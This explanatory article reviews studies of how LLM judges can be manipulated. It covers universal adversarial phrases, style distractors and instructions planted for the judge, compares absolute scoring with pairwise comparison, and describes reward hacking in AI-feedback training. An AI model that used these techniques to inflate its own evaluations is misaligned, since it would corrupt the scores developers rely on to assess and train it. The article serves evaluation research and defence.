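# Why absolute-score LLM judging can be more manipulable than pairwise comparison

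## How an LLM judge scores one response or compares two

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses the quality of text. A developer gives it a question, one or more answers and an instruction such as "rate this answer for accuracy", and the model returns a verdict. Human assessment is slow and expensive, so developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots on benchmarks, mark written work, and produce feedback for training other models.

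LLM judges work in two main formats. In absolute (or pointwise) scoring, the judge gives a single response a number on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. The format affects how easily someone can get a better verdict without improving the response. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) found that short added phrases inflated absolute scores far more readily than they won comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that changes of style swayed comparisons more readily than absolute scores. Comparing these results requires attention to what the judge outputs in each format.

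### Scoring one answer

Suppose a user asks why mountaintops are cold even though they are closer to the sun. Answer 1 explains that rising air expands because pressure falls with height, and that expanding air cools. Answer 2 says only that thin air holds less heat.

Under absolute scoring the two answers go to the judge in separate prompts, and neither prompt contains the other answer. The simplest method is to take the number that the model prints. Behind that number, however, lies a set of probabilities: a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including each score on the scale. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can compute an expected score, which is each possible score times its probability, summed:

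expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

With invented probabilities, and a judge that always prints the likeliest score, the two answers might come out like this:

| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.7 |

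The printed scores tie, but Answer 1's expected score is half a point higher. If an added phrase raised Answer 2's expected score from 3.7 to 3.9, its printed score could stay at 4, so an experiment that records only printed scores may miss small effects. Raina and colleagues used expected scores where they could, but used printed scores for GPT-3.5 because its interface gave no token probabilities. Tripathi and colleagues computed a similar weighted score on a scale of 1 to 7.

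Absolute scoring still depends on the layout of the prompt. Many prompts list the possible scores with a description of each. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated that list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge unaffected by position would then pick each one 20% of the time. On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. Across the six judges tested, reordering the scores changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

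### Comparing two answers

Exam researchers used pairwise comparison with human markers long before language models existed, on the view that people find it easier to say which of two scripts is better than to grade each alone. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) tested whether the same holds for models and found that it largely did for the moderate-sized open models of the time. On SummEval, most models of three billion parameters or more reached correlations with human ratings of 30 to 50 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) when they compared summaries, while the best of them reached only 10 to 20 when asked for a score. The study measured accuracy on honest text, so it leaves open how either format behaves when someone tampers with the text.

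A comparison also yields probabilities. If the prompt labels the first answer A and the second B, the evaluator takes the judge's next-token probability for each label and divides the probability of A by the sum of the two. The result, F(i,j), is the judge's probability that answer i is better than answer j when i is shown first.

F depends on the order of the answers. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In the mountain example, the judge might favour whichever answer it sees first, giving Answer 1 a probability of 0.85 when Answer 1 comes first and Answer 2 a probability of 0.60 when the order is swapped.

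LLM judges often change their verdict when the order of the responses changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran four families of open-weight models on 194 prompts, with every pair in both orders, and found that 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order changed. A judge that tossed a fair coin each time would reverse itself on half the pairs, so a higher rate suggests that order has a systematic effect. The direction of the effect varies, even for the same model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary on SummEval, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. An evaluator therefore cannot look up a model's position bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

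The usual correction is to run both orders and average:

p_ij = ½ [F(i,j) + 1 − F(j,i)]

The second term is the probability that answer i wins when it stands second. For the mountain answers, p_12 = ½ [0.85 + 1 − 0.60] = 0.625 and p_21 = ½ [0.60 + 1 − 0.85] = 0.375, which add up to 1, as they should. Some evaluators use whole verdicts instead of probabilities. The protocol in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, counts a win only if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie. Under that rule the mountain answers tie, even though Answer 1 has the higher averaged probability.

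Averaging has a price, which a simple model makes visible. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the probability that the first-shown answer wins as

σ(quality gap + style gap + position term)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into ½. The style gap is the difference between the answers in some feature such as elaboration, multiplied by the weight that the judge gives to that feature. Take two answers equal in style, with a quality gap of 1. With no position bias the better answer wins with probability 0.73. With a position term of 3 it wins with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second, and the average is 0.55. The better answer stays ahead, but most of the judge's preference for it has gone. Awuni and colleagues make the same point about whole verdicts: averaging cancels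 the pull of position, and it also turns every reversed pair into a tie and discards whatever real preference the judge had there.

In this model, swapping the order of the answers does not remove a judge's preference for elaborate answers, because that preference favors the same answer in both orders. Xu, Zeng and their co-authors prove that no number of comparisons can separate this preference from real quality when each answer appears in only one style. The predicted verdicts stay exactly the same if we credit every elaborate answer with a little more quality and reduce the judge's assumed preference for elaboration by the same amount. Separating the two requires outside information, such as trusted human labels or the same content written in both styles.

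Position bias can depend on what the answers contain. In control tests in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every pair of identical plain answers a tie. Their verdicts differed between orders when only one answer contained something that looked like citations. A test for position bias on plain text may therefore miss a bias that a manipulated answer triggers.

### From comparisons to a ranking

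With more than two answers, the evaluator averages each answer's win probabilities over the whole set of N answers:

s_i = (p_i1 + p_i2 + … + p_iN) / N

An answer's comparison with itself counts as ½ under the formula for p_ij. If a third answer to the mountain question blames the wind, and loses to Answer 1 with probability 0.90 and to Answer 2 with probability 0.80, the averages are 0.675 for Answer 1, 0.558 for Answer 2 and 0.267 for Answer 3. Sorting these averages gives the ranking. Liusie and colleagues used a coarser version that counts wins and divides by the number of comparisons. In absolute scoring, the evaluator sorts the scores directly and makes far fewer calls to the judge.

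A judge's scores and its comparisons can rank the same answers differently. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models judge the same answers in both formats. When the answers came from models of very different strength, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its own comparisons 77.7% of the time. When all the answers came from one model and were close in quality, agreement fell to 41.5%. Because a score and a comparison are not two measurements of one underlying opinion, a manipulation may affect one without affecting the other.

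### Where the verdicts go

In an AI feedback pipeline (often called RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an LLM judge does work that human raters would otherwise do in training another model. The judge can provide preference labels by marking which of two responses is better, and the model learns to produce more like that one. It can also filter, picking the best of several responses from the model so that only that one is added to the training data or shown to the user. Or its judgment can be the reward the model receives for a response. Both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison can supply preference labels, since a developer can score two responses separately and compare the scores. A direct reward has to be a number, which absolute scoring produces immediately but pairwise comparison produces only as the probability that the response beats a chosen alternative.

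Pipelines also tend to give the judge hard cases, because the competing responses usually come from the same model. Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict differed between the two orders of presentation. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge they tested, verdicts differed on 7.2% of pairs when the answers were of mixed quality and 25.0% when they were closely matched. For GPT-5-Chat, the shares were 14.3% and 43.6%. These figures include random variation between runs as well as position bias. Newer judges may do better, but a small influence is still most likely to decide the result when the pair is close.

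### Three kinds of manipulation

An adversarial phrase is a short text added to a response to get a better verdict from the judge without improving the response. It may be a string of words that happens to raise the score, or an instruction addressed to the judge. Raina and colleagues studied universal phrases, which an attacker can add unchanged to any response.

A change of style rewrites the response without changing its substance. Tripathi and colleagues call the changed feature a distractor if it is irrelevant to the criterion the judge has to apply. They tested an assertive tone, dense and wordy prose, and flattery. Rewriting Answer 2 to sound like a professor of meteorology, without adding any physics, would introduce a distractor. Such rewrites read as ordinary prose, and an honest writer might produce them without thinking of the judge.

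Training can exploit a judge's errors without an attacker. When a judge supplies the reward, the model produces many responses and training reinforces those the judge rates highly. If the judge overrates some habit of wording, the model drifts towards it over thousands of updates. This is reward hacking, in which reward rises through the judge's errors while the responses get no better. The errors that training finds can change as the model changes, so a judge that withstands every phrase on a fixed list could still be exploited.

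### Measuring the effect

Under absolute scoring, the most direct measure of a manipulation's effect is the rise in score, which is the average score with the manipulation minus the average without it. Under pairwise comparison, it is the change in win probability. Before manipulation, win probability averages 0.50 across a full set of rivals. A rise of one point on a five-point scale can't be converted into a rise in win probability, such as from 0.50 to 0.54, because the two have no common unit. Raina and colleagues also caution against comparing the raw figures.

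Change in rank can measure the effect of manipulation in both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison. Raina and colleagues manipulated one response at a time, left the others unchanged, and recorded its new rank. They then averaged these ranks over all the responses to a prompt. If the manipulation has no effect, the average is the middle rank, which is 8.5 for 16 summaries or 3.5 for 6 dialogue replies. If it always puts the manipulated response first, the average is 1.

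The flip rate also works for both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison. It is the share of cases in which a manipulation reverses which of two responses the judge prefers. Under absolute scoring, the preferred response is the one with the higher score. Tripathi and colleagues recorded the judge's preference between two responses, then rewrote the losing response and asked again, counting a flip if the rewritten version won. Some flips would happen anyway because judges vary from run to run, so a flip rate is more informative when compared with the rate for an edit that should make no difference.

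The question is whether the same manipulation, at the same effort, changes decisions more often under one format than under the other when the judge, the responses and the criterion are held fixed. A decision here means a rank or a choice between two responses. Effort covers the number of added words, the number of trial verdicts an attacker may collect from a judge, and, for a model in training, the amount of training. "The same manipulation" can mean two things. Tripathi and colleagues tested both formats on the same rewritten text. Raina and colleagues used the same search procedure and word limit for both formats, but let the search find a different phrase for each. The first design tests how the formats respond to one given text, and the second tests how well they resist an attacker who knows which format is in use.

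## The experiment that found absolute scores easier to inflate

The claim that absolute scores are easier to manipulate comes from an experiment Raina and colleagues published in 2024. They tested universal phrases on one small open model, using both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, then tried the same phrases on three other judges.

### The design

The texts came from two collections used to test automatic evaluation. SummEval has 100 news passages with 16 machine-written summaries of each, and TopicalChat has 60 dialogues with 6 machine-written replies to each. Human raters had graded the texts in each collection on four qualities, and the average of the four is the overall quality grade. Raina and colleagues targeted overall quality in both collections, as well as consistency in the summaries (whether the facts agree with the passage) and continuity in the replies (how well the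 reply carries on the conversation).

Raina and colleagues fitted adversarial phrases of one to four words to their main judge, FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They fitted a separate phrase for each format and each quality. For the fitting they used a fifth of the passages and dialogues, with two responses to each, for a total of 40 summaries and 24 replies. They then tested the phrases on all the responses to the remaining passages and dialogues, 1,280 summaries and 288 replies that had played no part in the fitting.

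They measured success by the average rank of the response with the phrase. A rank of 1 means that response always came first, while 8.5 for summaries or 3.5 for replies means the phrase had no effect.

### Results on the main judge

These are the results for the four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl:

| Quality judged | Average score, before and after | Rank in absolute scoring | Win probability, before and after | Rank in pairwise comparison |
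|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 1.03 | 50.00% → 51.34% | 7.96 |
| SummEval, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 1.71 | 50.00% → 57.10% | 6.32 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 1.07 | 50.00% → 53.94% | 3.16 |

Under absolute scoring, adding a four-word phrase to almost any summary, good or bad, ranked it first for overall quality. The average score rose by a full point on a five-point scale, and the average rank went from 8.50 to 1.03. Under pairwise comparison, adding a four-word phrase moved a summary up by about half a place. On TopicalChat, the absolute score rose by 1.70 points, and the reply with the phrase nearly always came first. It gained about a third of a place under pairwise comparison.

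Even very short phrases inflated absolute scores. One word raised the average TopicalChat score from 2.93 to 3.61 and the rank to 1.54, and each further word improved the rank again. In pairwise comparison on SummEval, longer phrases did not steadily improve the rank. The ranks for overall quality were 7.48 with one word, 9.75 with two, 6.97 with three and 7.96 with four, so adding the two-word phrase made a summary rank worse. The best of the four phrases gained only about one and a half places out of 16.

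Pairwise comparison was still somewhat vulnerable. The largest pairwise effect in the table came from the four-word phrase for consistency, which raised the win probability to 57.10% and moved a summary up by about two places. An advantage of that size could decide a close contest.

FlanT5-xl's lower accuracy when it gives scores may have widened the gap between the two formats on SummEval, but it can't explain the gap on TopicalChat. On SummEval, the model's comparisons of overall quality had a correlation of 54.6 with human ratings (where 100 is perfect), while its scores had a correlation of only 24.6. A judge that inaccurate might be easy to sway with anything. On TopicalChat, the two formats were almost equally accurate, at 38.8 for comparisons and 36.2 for scores, yet the gap in ranks was still 3.16 against 1.07.

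The prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation. Raina and colleagues used long prompts for absolute scoring, which defined the quality and listed the steps of the evaluation. For pairwise comparison, they used a one-line question asking which text was better. The experiment had no condition that separated the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the format.

Better phrases for pairwise comparison may also exist that the search did not find. Raina and colleagues tried a second search method that started from the phrases they already had. The pairwise ranks barely changed, from 7.96 to 7.88 on SummEval and from 3.16 to 3.18 on TopicalChat. But the same method weakened the absolute-scoring phrases, changing the SummEval rank from 1.03 to 2.42. Its failure to improve the pairwise phrases is therefore poor evidence that no stronger ones exist.

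### Phrases carried over to other judges

Someone who wants to cheat often can't experiment on the judge that will score the work. Raina and colleagues therefore tested the phrases fitted to FlanT5-xl, unchanged, on other judges (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5). The table gives the average rank under absolute scoring with four-word phrases, except for one cell that shows a one-word result because the appendix has no other.

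| Quality judged | Rank if no effect | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 8.50 | 2.30 | 10.46 | 9.48 |
| SummEval, consistency | 8.50 | 7.82 | 10.07 | 7.63 (one word) |
| TopicalChat, overall | 3.50 | 1.09 | 2.98 | 3.79 |
| TopicalChat, continuity | 3.50 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.86 |

Of the eleven four-word results, five show a large gain in rank, two show a small gain, and four show a loss. On SummEval, the phrase for overall quality raised Llama2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44. It lowered the average scores of the other two models, GPT-3.5 (from 3.76 to 3.52) and Mistral-7B (from 1.92 to 1.83), so a cheat who added the phrase there would usually have ranked lower than without it.

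Longer phrases were sometimes less effective at inflating scores. On TopicalChat, the three-word phrase for overall quality raised GPT-3.5's average score from 2.57 to 3.61 and improved the rank to 2.28. Adding the fourth word lowered the score to 2.36 and worsened the rank to 3.79, below the middle. Raina and colleagues suggest that the longer phrases had begun to fit quirks of FlanT5-xl that GPT-3.5 lacks.

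They also suggest that a broad quality such as overall merit may be harder to attack on stronger judges than a narrow one. The continuity results fit that idea, since the phrase worked on all three judges, but the consistency results don't. Consistency is also narrow, yet the four-word phrase left Llama2-7B's average score almost unchanged (2.37 before and 2.38 after) and lowered the ranks that Mistral-7B gave. The collection and the phrase seem to matter at least as much as the breadth of the quality.

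The first table above leaves out continuity on FlanT5-xl because the published figures are doubtful. The paper's appendix has exactly the same numbers for FlanT5-xl and GPT-3.5, so one table is almost certainly a copy of the other. The figures are probably GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 gave whole-number scores on 48 test dialogues, so each of its averages has to be a whole number divided by 48. Every reply's average in the duplicated tables fits that pattern after rounding, while many of FlanT5-xl's averages for overall quality do not. If the figures are GPT-3.5's, the continuity phrase's success on GPT-3.5 stands, and the tables lack the true absolute-scoring result for FlanT5-xl.

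Raina and colleagues claim much more in their abstract than these tables support. They write that on unseen models "irrespective of the assessed text, maximum scores are predicted", and in the introduction they name Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT as judges that return the maximum. One result comes close, an average continuity score of 4.85 out of 5 from GPT-3.5 with a one-word phrase. The highest average for any transferred phrase was 4.44 from Llama2-7B and 3.30 from Mistral-7B. Some phrases reached first place with scores well below the maximum. Llama2-7B's average for overall quality on TopicalChat rose only from 2.32 to 3.09, which was enough for a rank of 1.09 because the replies had started with nearly equal scores. In the body of the paper, they describe the transfer on SummEval as a mixed success, which is closer to what they found.

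A failed transfer is weak evidence that a judge is safe. Phrases that Raina and colleagues fitted directly to Llama2-7B worked at least as well in absolute scoring as those transferred from FlanT5-xl. They did not report the same test for Mistral-7B or GPT-3.5, so even if those judges resisted the transferred phrases, they may have been vulnerable to phrases fitted to them.

### How much of the result concerns the format

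The transfer tests are less informative about pairwise comparison. Raina and colleagues tried the pairwise phrases on other judges and found a mild effect at best, but those phrases had barely worked on FlanT5-xl, so a weak effect elsewhere is unsurprising. They left GPT-3.5 out of the pairwise tests because of the cost. Comparing 16 summaries in every pairing and both orders takes 240 calls per passage, while scoring them takes 16. The evidence that pairwise comparison resists a phrase made for it therefore comes from one judge, FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters.

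Absolute scoring can also be robust. Raina and colleagues fitted phrases to UniEval, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to evaluate summaries, scoring each one separately. The four-word phrase for overall quality moved summaries down from rank 8.50 to 11.90, and the phrase for coherence moved them down to 12.35. Only the phrase for fluency improved their rank, modestly, to 7.26. UniEval and FlanT5-xl both gave absolute scores, so asking for such a score doesn't necessarily lead to the large inflation seen on FlanT5-xl. The judge's training matters too. A general-purpose model that follows a scoring prompt may give high marks to many more odd inputs than a model trained for that one task.

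The phrases were also conspicuous to a human reader, because few people would end a summary with such strings of words. Raina and colleagues tried to catch them automatically with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. In a test set where half the texts carried a phrase, their best setting for the four-word overall-quality phrases caught 81% of the manipulated summaries, and 65% of the summaries it flagged were manipulated. On TopicalChat the figures were 85% and 79%. For the two-word phrase on SummEval, the filter caught 99% of the manipulated summaries, but only 54% of its flags were correct, barely better than the 50% it would have achieved by flagging every summary.

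All four general-purpose judges date from 2022 or 2023, and none was given scored examples before judging. Raina and colleagues note that examples might make a judge more robust, but they did not test this. Their result is strong evidence that short phrases can greatly inflate the absolute scores that some prompted models give, but weaker evidence of how large pairwise comparison's advantage is in general.

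### Later tests of both formats

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested a wider set of 15 manipulations in both formats, using a framework they built called RobustJudge. They applied the manipulations to deliberately poor answers, which they had checked by hand. Under absolute scoring, the judge saw only the manipulated poor answer. Under pairwise comparison, it saw a manipulated poor answer beside a good reference answer, in both orders. Most of the manipulations differ from those of Raina and colleagues. They include instructions addressed to the judge, worded to suit each format, and whole responses rewritten to raise its verdict.

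The strongest manipulation combined several kinds of added instructions. On machine translation, averaged over four judges, it succeeded in 94.55% of cases under absolute scoring and 51.06% under pairwise comparison. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't clearly confirm the 2024 result.

Under absolute scoring, RobustJudge counts an attack as successful whenever the judge's score rises by more than an automatic measure of the answer's quality does. Even a tiny rise can count, and if the added text lowers the measured quality, the score doesn't need to rise at all. For example, an attack succeeds if it moves a poor translation from 2 to 3 out of 10 while the measured quality stays the same, although the translation would still lose to almost any competent rival. Under pairwise comparison, the same translation has to beat the reference answer to count as a success. Li,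 Xu and their co-authors acknowledge that a higher score does not necessarily change a decision. A fairer test would measure how often the manipulated answer overtakes the reference in both formats.

RobustJudge's pairwise figure of 51.06% is also more worrying than the 2024 experiment's 51.34%. In the 2024 experiment, the phrase had almost no effect, because the average win probability was already 50% before manipulation. In RobustJudge, the manipulated answer is known to be bad and should nearly always lose, yet the judge failed to choose the good reference answer about half the time. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes, because the measure doesn't subtract the errors the judge makes on unmanipulated answers. Even so, comparison with a good answer was far from a reliable defence.

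The pairwise failure rate also varied by task. Averaged over three manipulations and four judges, it was 69.6% for summaries of news articles but about 30% for mathematics, logic and factual recall. Li and colleagues suggest that summaries leave more room for superficial manipulation because the judge has to weigh partly subjective qualities such as fluency and relevance. Mathematical answers can be judged against a firmer standard.

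An earlier version of the paper has results for each judge, and some of them run against the general pattern. For one of the stronger manipulations on news summaries, the success rates for four open models of seven or eight billion parameters were:

| Judge | Absolute scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 90% |
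| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 65% |

Manipulation succeeds on average 87.5% of the time against absolute scoring and 83.1% against pairwise comparison, so the advantage of pairwise comparison almost disappears, even though the test for success is easier to meet in absolute scoring. Against Mistral-7B, the combined manipulation was more successful in pairwise comparison (97.5%) than in absolute scoring (90%). RobustJudge therefore agrees with the 2024 result that absolute scoring is easier to manipulate on average, but not for every judge, task and manipulation.

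The experiment does less to settle the original question about short phrases. The benchmark included the method of Raina and colleagues, which worked poorly on the newer judges. Phrases and suffixes from this family of searches lowered the quality-adjusted score on average for all four judges. Li and colleagues gave every search a fixed, limited budget, so an attacker with a larger one might have done better. The result is consistent with the weaker results in the 2024 transfer tests, where phrases made for one judge often failed on another.

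### Newer judges and absolute scores

Better-known models were not clearly safe when they gave absolute scores. In the earlier version of the RobustJudge paper, the average success rate over seven manipulations was 71.26% for GPT-4o, 75.20% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 69.00% for JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging. These rates use the same generous definition of success and differ little between the models. The average quality-adjusted rise in score differed more, at 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for DeepSeek-R1, where 1 is the full range.

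Changing the judge's prompt could matter as much as changing the model. One manipulation succeeded against Mistral-7B in 37.5% of cases with a plain judging prompt and in 96.25% with a more elaborate one from a popular benchmark. That difference is larger than the average gap between formats for the strongest manipulation. It adds to the doubt about the 2024 experiment, where the prompts for the two formats differed greatly in length and detail.

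Deployed systems may have defences that a bare model lacks. When Li and colleagues submitted a poor answer with ordinary added instructions to Alibaba's PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service, the score stayed at 2.0. A more elaborate manipulation raised it to 8.0, so a test using only the ordinary instructions would have missed the weakness.

More recent graders show the same unevenness. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that scored student answers one at a time and found an average attack success rate of 56.9%. Rates were below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two of the three types of manipulation and as high as 100% for Llama-3.1-8B.

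That study had no pairwise condition, so it can't show whether comparison would have protected the weaker graders. No direct replication of the 2024 experiment on judges from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, although one could be easy to miss in a scattered literature. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) selected the 45 works in their review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from 863. A replication would have to fit phrases to a current judge separately for each format, as Raina and colleagues did for FlanT5-xl, and count the changes in rank or choice under both. Without one, the gap between 1.03 and 7.96 is a measurement of only one small model from 2022.

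## Why a small rise in score can produce a large rise in rank

The ranks of 1.03 and 7.96 depend partly on how far each phrase moved the judge's verdict and partly on how far apart the judge had placed the rival summaries before anyone added a phrase. LLM judges often give scores within a narrow part of the scale. This score compression lets a small rise move a response past many rivals. A coarse scale can instead hide a manipulation, because a change smaller than one step may leave the printed score unchanged.

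### How far a phrase has to lift a summary

Each of SummEval's 16 summaries of a passage comes from a different summarising system. In an appendix, Raina and colleagues give each system's average score over the 80 test passages. With no phrase added, FlanT5-xl's average scores for overall quality range from 3.61 for the lowest system to 3.79 for the highest on a five-point scale, so a rise of 0.19 would move the lowest system above the highest. The four-word phrase added 1.01. Even the lowest system then averaged 4.62, far above any system's average without the phrase.

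The margin was much smaller for consistency, where the clean averages ran from 3.61 to 4.00, a range of 0.39, and the longest phrase added 0.47.

Systems' scores can differ more within a passage than these averages do. A system may write the best summary of one article and the worst of another, and averaging over 80 articles evens out such differences. The table compares the actual consistency ranks with the ranks that would result if each system received its average score on every passage.

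| Words in phrase | Rise in average score | Rank calculated from the averages | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 2.49 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.47 | 1.0 | 1.71 |

With the longest phrase, every system's average rises above every clean average, so the calculation puts the manipulated summary first every time. Its actual rank was 1.71. On some passages, either the rivals were further apart than the averages suggest or the phrase added less than usual. (The appendix has identical figures for three words and four, which may be a copying error.)

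### Similar rises, different ranks

A rank also depends on the number of competitors, since second place out of 16 is a better result than second out of 6. Converting the rank into the share of rivals beaten removes that difference. For an average rank r among N responses, with a tie counted as half a win, the share is

share of rivals beaten = (N − r) / (N − 1)

The next table applies this to five results from the same appendix. The third column gives the range of the average scores before manipulation.

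| Judge and material | Phrase | Clean range | Rise in score | Rank | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl, summaries, overall | 4 words | 0.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 of 16 | 99.8% |
| FlanT5-xl, summaries, consistency | 4 words | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.71 of 16 | 95% |
| Llama2-7B, replies, overall | 1 word | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.57 of 6 | 89% |
| GPT-3.5, replies, overall | 3 words | 1.11 | 1.04 | 2.28 of 6 | 74% |
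| Mistral-7B, replies, overall | 4 words | 0.22 | 0.04 | 2.98 of 6 | 60% |

GPT-3.5 raised the manipulated reply's score more than three times as much as Llama2-7B did, but the reply beat fewer rivals because GPT-3.5 had spread the honest replies' scores over a much wider range. On Mistral-7B, a rise of 0.04 was enough to beat 60% of rivals, though the phrase that produced it would seem harmless to someone who saw only the scores.

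FlanT5-xl's range was narrow because it failed to separate summaries that differed, not because the 16 systems were equally good. GPT-3.5 gave summaries from the same systems average scores from 3.00 to 4.00 for overall quality, and its scores agreed much better with human ratings (a correlation of 52.5, against 24.6 for FlanT5-xl). FlanT5-xl's use of expected scores may have contributed. When a judge spreads its probability over the whole scale, the expected score moves towards the middle, whatever the text.

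Compression alone can't explain the headline result. If FlanT5-xl had spread the systems over a full point, as GPT-3.5 did, a rise of 1.01 would still have moved the lowest average just past the highest. Compression matters more for the consistency scores. GPT-3.5's consistency averages span 0.59 points, so with that spread a rise of 0.47 would not have lifted the weakest system past the strongest.

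### Putting win probabilities on another scale

Pairwise ranks also depend on how far apart the summaries score. In FlanT5-xl's pairwise results for summaries, rank changes by roughly one place for every three percentage points of win probability. If the summaries of a passage were evenly spaced at that distance, their average win probabilities would cover about 45 points, for example from 28% to 73%. Adding a phrase worth one or two points would then do little to a summary's rank. Pairwise comparison may therefore have had an advantage in this experiment partly because it separated the unaltered summaries better.

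Scores and win probabilities have no common unit, and converting the probability into log-odds solves only part of that problem. The log-odds of a probability p are

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A win probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. The four-word pairwise phrase for overall quality raised the win probability to 51.34%, or log-odds of about 0.05. The phrase for consistency raised it to 57.10% (about 0.29), and the phrase for TopicalChat replies raised it to 53.94% (about 0.16).

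Log-odds make it easier to compare pairwise effects that start from different win rates. A shift of 0.29 raises a 50% win rate to 57%, but a 90% win rate only to about 92%. In the logistic model described earlier, both changes reflect the same effect on the judge, a little under a third of the effect of a quality gap of 1.

The conversion does not show whether 0.29 in log-odds is more or less than 0.47 points on a five-point scale. To find out, an evaluator could have the same judge both score and compare a set of honest responses, then measure how score gaps relate to win rates. Suppose a response scoring 0.1 points above its rival wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds. If log-odds kept rising at that rate for larger gaps, the rise of 1.01 points would equal about 4.1, far more than the pairwise phrase's 0.05. If it took a full point to reach 60%, the same rise would equal only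 0.41. Raina and colleagues do not report this relation for FlanT5-xl, and it may be loose, since a judge's scores and comparisons often rank the same answers differently.

An average win probability can also understate a manipulation's effect. A response that wins 90% of the time against one rival and 10% of the time against another has an average of 50%. A manipulation that adds 1 to the log-odds in both contests raises the two probabilities to 96% and 23%. The new average is about 60%, which corresponds to a log-odds increase of only 0.39. The figures of 0.05 and 0.29 therefore summarize the average result, and the effect on individual pairs could be larger.

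### Generous scores and frequent ties

Newer judges also tend to score within a narrow range. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it.

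Whole-number scores that cluster in a narrow range often tie. On the 1-to-5 scale, Llama3-70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs tied. For InternLM2.5-20B, 69% tied.

A longer scale broke many of these ties, but not always in favour of the better response. Moving from a 5-point scale to a 10-point one cut InternLM2.5-20B's ties from 69% to about 34%. Its share of correct verdicts rose by 17.4 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 17.8, so it broke ties no better than random guessing would. Llama3-70B did better, with correct verdicts rising by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3.

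Some judges compress their scores by rarely using the top of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 study of essay marking, human raters put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, while five related judges each put at most 9.3% of their predictions for any trait at those levels. A manipulation has more room to raise the score from such a judge than from one that already gives nearly everything an 8.

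Ties are common even when one response is right and the other wrong. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired correct programs with faulty ones and had ten models score each program from 1 to 5. Between 36.7% and 60.4% of pairs tied, depending on the judge. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, scored the faulty one higher in 7.3%, and tied on the rest. Breaking those ties at random would bring its accuracy to about 69%. It was right about 76% of the time when it compared the programs directly, so its scores did not reflect all of its ability to tell them apart.

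### How many levels a scale is worth

A scale with more numbers helps only if the judge uses them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5, scoring from 0 to 100, used only about 20 different values, and that two responses received the same score 67% of the time. If GPT-5 had used 20 values equally often and scored each response independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied.

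Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured this loss of resolution by asking how often two randomly chosen responses receive the same score. If the judge gives score k with probability p_k, the tie probability is the sum of the squares, and its inverse is the effective number of levels:

effective levels = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_K²)

A judge that used all five points equally often would have five effective levels, while one that gave 70% of responses a 4, 15% a 3 and 15% a 5 would have fewer than two.

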